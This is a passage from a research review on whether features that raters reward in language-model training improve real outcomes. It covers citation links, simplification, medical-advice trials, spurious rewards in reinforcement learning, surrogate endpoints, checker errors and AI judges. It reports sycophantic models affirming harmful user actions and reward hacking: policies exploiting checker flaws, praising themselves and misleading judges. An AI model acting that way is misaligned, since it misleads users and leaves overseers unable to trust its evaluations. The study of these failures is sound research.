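When Theta gave no explanation, adding links to sources raised participants' accuracy by 6 points if Theta was right and by 10 if it was wrong. Participants also spent longer on the questions. The increase was largest when Theta was wrong, from an average of 0.89 minutes to 1.39. Many wrote that Theta's answer had conflicted with the linked pages and that they had trusted the pages.

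When Theta was wrong, people did best with sources and no explanation, but with sources alone they were also less willing to accept its right answers. By the table's figures, adding an explanation to the sources improves decisions on average if Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. Participants rated answers with both features as better justified than answers with sources alone, so for a fairly accurate chatbot, the higher-rated design also leads to better decisions on average.

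Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly more often than those who had links but did not click (37.0% compared with 24.2%), though they still usually gave the wrong answer. Some of the gap between the two groups may be because careful people click more often.

Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so their result applies only to good sources. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which suggests that bad links could mislead people who don't open them. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analyzed, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. To test whether rewarding the number of citations is a bias, researchers would need to repeat Kim and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant links,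 which neither study did.

Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, and 16.7% of the time when it did not. They also rated contradictory explanations as less well justified (5.13 versus 5.59).

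A developer who trained Theta to raise these ratings might remove the contradictions without correcting the answers, and readers would lose a useful warning. Something similar happened in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the trained model argued more consistently and evaluators approved more of its wrong answers. The evidence from Theta is weaker because the contradictions arose by accident, in explanations for only three of the twelve questions, and those three may have been easier to get right.

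### Simpler wording

Text simplification is the clearest case of a feature that readers like and that also helps them, as shown in a randomized study at Google, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). This study also comes closest to a full outcome test, because Guidroz and colleagues first optimized the simplification against AI judges and then measured an outcome that didn't depend on those judges.

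They had a Gemini model rewrite difficult texts in simpler language. A second model scored the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10, and a third compared it with the original, claim by claim, and scored errors such as lost details or invented facts. Another model then revised the rewriting instructions to raise

readability score − error score

averaged over a development set of short texts. They stopped after 824 rounds, when the score had leveled off. Without the error term, the process could have raised readability by leaving out whatever was hard to explain.

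In the study, 4,563 adults read excerpts from 31 texts in six subject areas. Guidroz and colleagues excluded people with an education in the subject and randomly assigned the rest to see the original text, the simplified one or both. Only half of the groups could look at the text while answering questions about it. Each text had two questions with five options each. The researchers wrote the questions from the original texts before seeing the simplified versions, so they could not favor information that the rewriting had preserved.

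Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). Guessing would give 20%, so if readers who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share who knew it rose from about 30% to 35%.

The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points (interval 8.7 to 20.6). It was 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Hiding the text lowered accuracy by up to about 9 points for both versions, but the simpler version's overall advantage of about 4 points remained. The simpler wording therefore probably did more than make the answers easier to find on the page.

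Participants found the simplified texts 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale and were 0.24 points more confident in their answers. Comprehension also improved overall, but the gains didn't match topic by topic. Confidence rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, two areas where Guidroz and colleagues list no gain in comprehension. A developer who had measured only confidence would have expected readers to understand more in these areas too.

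Simplification helped most on questions that few readers of the original had answered correctly. Part of this pattern would appear even if simplification did nothing, because a question that one group answers unusually badly tends to get better results from another group. But chance can't plausibly explain the three largest gains, of 38, 28 and 28 points, given an average of about 130 answers per question in each group. All three questions were about biomedical texts.

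There is good reason, then, to train a reward model to favor simpler wording in difficult medical texts for readers without a background in the subject. The case is weaker for texts that such readers already understand fairly well. The study's findings also don't cover experts, who may need the precision of technical terms. The excerpts were short, because longer texts in a pilot study had turned the comprehension test into a search for the right passage.

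### Comparisons of whole models

Some user studies compare entire models instead of varying one feature. They can show whether preferences or benchmark scores predict what users achieve, but not which property of the responses is responsible.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, who worked with one of seven models or without any. They had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some models suggested code as the programmer typed, while others answered questions in a chat window. The table compares how often programmers accepted the suggested code with the change in time per task from the average of 400 seconds without a model. The times combine the suggestion and chat versions of each model.

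| Model | Suggestions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |

Programmers accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b least often, yet the model seems to have saved them more than a minute per task. They accepted suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama-7b more often, but it saved them no time. A developer who chose between the two by acceptance rate would pick the less useful model.

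Of these figures, only the time saved by GPT-3.5 is statistically significant, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. The chat versions provide better evidence. Programmers with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b (the 95% interval is 2.8% to 38.7%), although they copied code from a slightly smaller share of the larger model's messages. Programmers also rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete suggestions, but performed about equally well with both. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

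Acceptance is a poor measure of usefulness partly because accepting a suggestion takes so little effort. Programmers sometimes accept one just to see it with proper formatting, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the difference in time saved. This check would improve on acceptance without requiring extra work from the programmer.

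The programmers' comments also suggest why they liked CodeLlama-34b less. The suggestions it made as they typed often seemed unrelated to the code so far, and its chat version took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others. Several programmers wanted the chat models to give only code, because reading explanations took time. An explanation that helps someone judge a factual answer may slow down someone who can run the program to check it. The study is better evidence that acceptance and productivity can differ than it is of how much time current models save, because its models are several generations old and its tasks were short.

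*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compares models' medical knowledge with their users' conclusions. In the trial, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom read scenarios such as the sudden onset of a severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website.

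When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

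The transcripts show where the information was lost:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the first loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only some of the important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more later in only seven of these. The models' responses were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

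The second loss happened between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of them were on the list. They did barely better than they would have by choosing at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Steyvers and colleagues found this kind of reliance when they varied the wording.

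Two measures that didn't involve human participants failed to predict these results. The first was MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. For the second, Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios. A developer who relied on simulated patients could therefore have approved a model that didn't help real users.

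The trial compares models with a control group, so it doesn't show which feature of their responses caused the failure. To test possible causes seen in the transcripts, researchers could vary whether the model asks about missing symptoms before it answers, or whether it ranks its suggestions and explains how they differ. Annotators might dislike the questions because they delay the answer. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios and models from 2024, and they say it is unclear whether newer models would do better with real users or only widen the gap between what the model can answer correctly and what the user concludes.

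### Agreement in personal conflicts

Advice about an argument with a friend or partner often has no correct answer to check it against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead measured what people intended to do afterwards. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the users described deception or other harm. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

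The study's 2025 preprint, which has the same title, describes two experiments that varied how agreeable the replies were. In one, participants considered a hypothetical chat about a conflict, and in the other they chatted live with a model. Agreeable replies reduced participants' willingness to take steps to repair the conflict by 28% in the hypothetical version and 10% in the live one, and both decreases were statistically significant. The live chat is closer to ordinary use, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

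In both experiments, participants who got agreeable replies rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A reward model trained on their quality ratings would favor the replies that made them less willing to reconcile. Other studies also found higher satisfaction and confidence without better decisions, but in these experiments the outcome got worse.

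In an exploratory analysis, the agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may be why they made people less willing to repair the conflict. If so, a model could perhaps avoid this effect by sympathizing with the user while also describing how the other person might see things. The experiments did not separate sympathy from the omission of the other person's view, just as the warmth experiments did not separate a friendly tone from validation.

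Willingness to repair a conflict is also a more debatable outcome than a correct diagnosis. Someone who has done nothing wrong may have good reason not to apologize, and a model that encouraged every user to make up would do well on this measure while giving some of them bad advice. Researchers could ask independent judges who was at fault in each conflict, then check whether a model's agreement makes users who were in the wrong less willing to apologize. They would also need to follow up, because an intention right after a chat may not lead to an apology and doesn't show how the user is doing weeks later.

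## Can an outcome improve without the feature being the cause?

Training can make a model more accurate even when the reward contains no information about its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. They compared the usual reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with several substitutes, including a coin toss. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

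| What earns a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 points |
| The same, but only on problems where that answer is wrong | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer written inside a box | +13.8 points |

In this case, random rewards raised accuracy by 20 points. A developer who saw the same gain after rewarding lists or citations would probably credit those features, even though they might not be the cause. The gains also depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards.

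A reward decided by coin toss has the same expected value for every response, so it favors none of them. With a KL penalty, the best policy under such a reward is the reference policy, and without one every policy is equally good. Best-of-N sampling with random scores would also leave the responses unchanged on average. The gain must therefore come from how reinforcement learning changes the model, not from the reward being maximized. Researchers disagree about how this happens.

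### Habits, memorized answers and clipping

Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a useful habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%.

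The model might simply use Python on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also made untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 21.6 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. This helps explain why the two models respond differently to training, since Llama had no comparable habit to strengthen. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by more, 21.4 points, so other changes, such as less repetition, may also have contributed.

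Another explanation is contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
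| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Random rewards might therefore have made it better at retrieving answers it had memorized. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competitions fit this account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models, the substitute rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

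Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this retrieval inside the model. They copied internal activations from a trained Qwen model into the untrained one and traced the retrieval of memorized answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. Llama showed no similar pattern. They could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. Training also raised accuracy slightly on LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorization. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they suspect that it had learned a better answer format.

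Wu, Zhang and colleagues then tested the rewards on problems that no model could have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, such as combinations of fractions, squares and cubes. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewards for inaccurate answers quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that contamination caused the gain on MATH-500, because the new test removed contamination and also changed the kind of problem. Habits that help with competition problems may not help with calculating many decimal places.

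Part of the gain may also reflect a poor starting measurement. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better on MATH-500 without its official chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's question. Training on random rewards largely brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team behind the random-reward experiment, describes an irrelevant prompt that added 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them takes almost no effort.

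The remaining explanation concerns the training method, GRPO, which makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the question and less likely if it is below. GRPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20% of its previous value, training stops pushing it further in that direction.

Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards would cancel on average. If a token starts at 50%, clipping pulls it back down when it rises above 60% and back up when it falls below 40%. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because its probability would be 102%, so only the upward pull remains. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. This could strengthen a habit or a memorized answer, so clipping is compatible with both of the other explanations.

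When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say these gains don't reflect real improvements in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got different results with the same model and reward. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without it often improved, while some runs with it got worse. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages out to about zero under random rewards, while a small effect in one direction can add up over hundreds of steps.

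They also found gains in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. They conclude that contamination can't be the explanation, although they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

### Gains on uncontaminated tasks

Logic puzzles provide better evidence that contamination isn't the only cause. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards and tested it on several tasks, including the Operation section of KOR-Bench, where models must apply newly defined rules. When given part of an Operation problem, the model never reproduced the rest, yet training with random rewards nearly doubled its accuracy on that section.

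| Test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model could already do. They sampled several answers to each problem and measured the share of problems where at least one answer was right. Random rewards mostly helped on tasks where this share was high, since training could then make the model produce the right answer more consistently. Random rewards raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on Operation from 60.4% to 69.2% but lowered it on MATH-500.

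In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions, called checkpoints, from different points in the original training of one model, OLMo-2-7B, and trained each one further on synthetic arithmetic word problems. An early checkpoint hardly improved, whatever the reward. At the end of the main training stage, rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when the training data had become more focused on particular tasks, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting level of 13.5%.

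Four of the eight runs produced most of this last gain and ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The 12 checkpoints from the later stage also varied widely, with average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points. So the earlier finding that random rewards don't help OLMo doesn't hold for every version of the model or every task.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and again assigned rewards at random. They ran 32 random seeds in each of two conditions. In one, the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and end with a number. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The model's accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%. With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%, while without it accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

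The best of 32 runs isn't a typical result, but it shows that a model can improve greatly without informative rewards or even real training questions. The instruction alone apparently brought out a way of answering that training could strengthen. Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't easily explain gains on these synthetic problems. The more general explanation is that training made models use their existing abilities more consistently. It remains unclear why random updates so often help.

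### Features that change together

Even an informative reward can improve an outcome through something other than the feature it targets. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in a box raised accuracy by 13.8 points, but the model also used Python more often. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain disappeared.

The following example, which uses the model's real accuracies but invented figures for boxes, shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of the Python answers and 40% of the others contain a box, and that the box itself has no effect on correctness. A policy that keeps only boxed answers then uses Python in

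(0.65 × 0.8) / (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4) ≈ 79%

of its answers, up from 65%. Accuracy rises from 49.4% to 53.9%, although boxes contribute nothing.

Tracking off-target features would show the increase in Python, but not whether Python caused the gain. Blocking a companion feature, as Shao and colleagues did, is a stronger test, but if Python helps this model, banning it lowers accuracy, which could hide a small benefit from the boxes. A fairer test would keep the share of Python answers at 65% and reward boxes separately among answers with and without Python.

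Blocking Python had different effects with other rewards and models. Rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500, so it must have strengthened something besides Python use. In OLMo2-7B-SFT, which is less accurate when it uses Python, blocking Python turned the box reward's loss into a gain of 8.9 points.

### Control runs

Each control tests a different explanation for a better outcome.

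| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random reward | Almost any training of this kind would have helped |
| A reward for the opposite feature | The outcome improves whichever way the feature changes |
| Equal distance from the reference policy | One policy gained more only because it changed more |
| A second model family | The gain depends on one family's habits or training data |
| Tasks newer than the model | The model remembered the test |
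| Edits that add only the feature | A companion feature caused the gain |
| The best prompt for the untrained model | The reference policy had an unfairly low score |

A random-reward control needs several runs, because results can vary as widely as they did for Mao and colleagues. With only one run per reward, chance could make a useful feature look worse than the random reward, or a worthless one look better. The control also doesn't identify companion features, since a random reward may not change the same ones as the reward being tested.

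To test the opposite feature, the developer would train one policy to use more lists and another to use fewer. If both improve by the same amount, the lists probably aren't responsible. If both get worse, the original amount may have been about right. The clean arithmetic test gave a clear result, with performance rising when accurate answers were rewarded and collapsing when the reward was reversed.

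Comparing the policies at equal distance from the reference policy matters because the same number of training steps can change them by different amounts. If any training teaches the model to finish its answers properly, the policy that changes more will gain more, whatever its reward was for. The developer can save both policies at several points and compare versions with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Shao and colleagues instead compared their policies after equal numbers of steps. Even at equal divergence, one policy may have changed a few answers greatly and the other many answers slightly.

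The second model should come from a different family, since related models can share training data. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A feature that produces no gain in the second family may still help the first, as Python does.

New tasks are safer than old ones, but a recent problem may still be familiar to the model because its author may have adapted an older one. Completion tests, which check whether a model can finish a problem from part of its text, can help, but they need a comparison model. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed models 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 exactly, but Llama3.1-8B also completed 3, so some endings are probably easy to guess.

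Edits come closest to isolating the feature, especially if the developer uses double rewrites to cancel unintended changes. But a feature that affects how a model reasons has to be present before the model reaches its answer, so editing finished text is not enough. Forcing the first sentence to mention Python, for example, introduces the feature early enough, but may also change everything that follows.

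### When a useful feature fails the test

A feature that helps can also fail the test, because a policy may learn a superficial imitation of it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an arithmetic experiment in which the reward program wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, the policy solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained without this error.

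Yet when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the same word, its accuracy rose. The model usually wrote the word as part of a useful calculation, so the easiest way to earn the reward also helped it solve problems. In the arithmetic experiment, the word alone was enough to get a wrong answer accepted, so that failure doesn't show that writing code is useless for arithmetic.

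Rewording can help detect such imitation. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a policy on the scores of a model that rates individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. That part of the reward depended on the wording of the steps, so it is weak evidence about whether sounder steps would improve the answers.

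Optimization can also be too weak to show a benefit. In the clean arithmetic test, rewarding only exact answers made training unstable, because the model almost never produced one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for being close. With a as the model's answer and b as the right one, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75, while an exact-answer rule would give 0. With partial credit, accuracy improved steadily. A developer who had tried only the exact-answer reward might have concluded that rewarding correctness doesn't improve arithmetic.

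The policy may also not be able to benefit from the reward yet. At the early OLMo-2 checkpoint, even rewards for correct answers added only 0.4 points on average. A positive control can reveal both problems. The developer trains the same policy on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but with a reward that should work. If that policy doesn't improve either, the test can't show that the feature is worthless.

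A model that starts with a high score has little room to show a benefit. On the Counterfactual section of KOR-Bench, where a model must reason from premises that contradict ordinary facts, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 86.4% and gained 2.4 points from correct rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.2% and gained 62.4 points. Correct rewards would have looked almost useless if only Llama had been tested. Harder questions would leave more room for improvement.

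To find out whether the feature or the scorer's version of it is at fault, the developer can combine the training result with an edit that adds the real feature.

| | Edited responses improve the outcome | Edited responses do not |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the score improves the outcome | The feature probably helps | A companion feature or the training itself probably caused the gain |
| Training on the score does not | The scorer's version is probably at fault, or the optimization was too weak | The feature probably adds nothing here, if the positive control worked and the outcome had room to improve |

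Rewarding a policy for the number of links it includes may train it to add irrelevant ones that don't help readers. But in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, real and relevant links helped people answer correctly. If the policy fails the outcome test, the developer should first try rewarding only links that support the claim.

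## When is the outcome measure itself only a proxy?

A developer who wants working software counts passed tests, and one who wants healthier patients might count correct diagnoses. Both counts are proxies for goals that are harder to measure. If optimizing a feature raises the count without advancing the real goal, the feature wrongly passes the outcome test. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades.

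### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers may have to follow patients for years to find out whether a heart drug saves lives, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure, called a surrogate endpoint. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

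The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also reduce deaths. Researchers first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats it suppressed to either the drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients taking one of the two drugs, 63 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the beats that doctors were counting, but they could also set off more dangerous rhythms.

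Two years earlier, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The surrogate S must predict the true outcome T, and it must also satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where Z is the treatment. In words, once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the true outcome. Irregular beats met the first requirement but not the second. The patients on the drugs had fewer irregular beats, so they should have died less often, and the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

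In an outcome test, Z is the policy that wrote the response, S is the measured outcome and T is the intended one. Suppose that programs work only if they pass their tests, and that 90% of the reference policy's passing programs work but only 70% of the optimized policy's do. If optimization raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, the share of all programs that work falls from 45% to 42%.

Prentice's condition applies to one treatment at a time. A measure may be a valid proxy when list formatting increases but not when confidence increases, just as a surrogate can be valid for one drug and misleading for another. Checking the condition also requires measuring the true outcome at least once, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

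### Tests and answer checkers

Program tests and answer checkers are among the outcome measures closest to the real goal, but they make two kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of right answers that it rejects. If a policy's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · a

As long as the two error rates stay the same, the measured change is the true change multiplied by one minus the sum of those rates. On the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so it would show a true gain of 10 points as about 9. An AI checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so it would still show an improvement, but of about 5 points.

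The checker's errors distort the comparison when their rates differ between the policies. Suppose the checker never rejects a right answer, and optimization leaves true accuracy at 50% but makes wrong answers look more plausible, so that the checker accepts 25% of them instead of 5%. Measured accuracy then rises from 52.5% to 62.5%.

There is evidence that error rates shift in this way. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that had no access to the correct answers. It caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so a policy that learned to solve hard problems would get too little credit for it.

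Whether a checker tends to reject right answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it examines. Rules that compare an answer with a known solution err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. Four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the known solutions. A policy could therefore seem to get better at math just by learning the notation that the checker accepts. Program tests more often accept wrong answers, because they can't cover every case. When researchers expanded the tests for one set of programming problems 80-fold, pass rates dropped by as much as 19 to 29%.

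In training, the structure of the errors matters more than their number. The table shows four results from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Checker error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Flipped rewards on 40% of the questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Tests that let some wrong programs pass | Measured reward was too high by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other tests hardly changed |
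| An AI judge that accepts generic openings | 94% of responses became "Thought Process:" |
| An AI judge that accepts some empty responses | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses |

A policy can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random, so such errors mostly slow its learning, though some models tolerate them less well. A Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions, and the Qwen model's tolerance may come partly from the model itself, since even random rewards improved a related model. Errors that the policy can trigger are far more damaging because training makes the trigger more common. A checker that wrongly accepts very few responses before training may wrongly accept thousands afterward if those few share a feature the policy can imitate.

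Even a checker that makes no errors can be only a proxy, because it may test only part of what the developer wants. On a set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they had labeled the examples correctly. After training, one model answered up to 74% of the hard puzzles by listing the labels instead of finding a rule. Whether to count these answers as correct depends on whether the developer wanted labels or reasoning.

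### A second AI judge

When open-ended answers can't be checked against a known solution, researchers often have a second AI judge, one that played no part in training, rate them. *BiasReducer*, published in September 2026, edits the last layer of a reward model so that features such as length and confidence affect the score less. To test whether this helps, it trains two small models with reinforcement learning, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, which the paper calls an independent evaluator, then rates the quality of their answers from 1 to 10, along with how wordy and how sycophantic they are.

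| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Unnecessary wordiness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

The word counts don't depend on a judge, and they show that the edited reward model led to shorter answers. The quality ratings are harder to interpret. If Claude Sonnet 5 rates wordy answers lower, Qwen's higher rating may partly reflect its shorter answers, which the edit was designed to produce. If instead the judge and the reward model both score confident answers higher, a policy could become more confident and less accurate without its quality rating falling. The same doubt applied to the simulated annotators in the early length experiments.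 Fact-checking a sample of answers would help settle it, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on how confidently it is stated.

AI judges from different companies are less independent than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If errors were equally correlated across every pair of judges, that correlation would be about 0.44. A developer who adds a third or fourth AI judge to confirm a result therefore gains less evidence than an independent judge would provide.

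In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested what a second judge might miss by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and gave a half-point bonus to responses with a chosen feature, such as praise for the response itself. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while a model trained without it scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

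A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the worse model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the self-praise also appealed to the Arena-Hard judge, but the evidence is mixed. The self-praising model did worse on a separate writing benchmark, and when they repeated the experiment with medical questions, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score too. The self-praising model's two-point lead on Arena-Hard in the first experiment may also be due to chance.

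A policy can even learn to mislead a judge that had no role in its training. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also won high scores from a separate "gold" judge by misleading it. These policies achieved an 89.6% win rate on an AI-judged creative writing test. Agreement between two judges is poor evidence of quality when both can be misled in the same way.

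### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality down into specific criteria, which seems to leave less room for a judge's taste. For a medical question, these might include naming a likely cause and advising the patient to see a doctor. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an AI judge considers met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this measure can fail. The judge may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something important.

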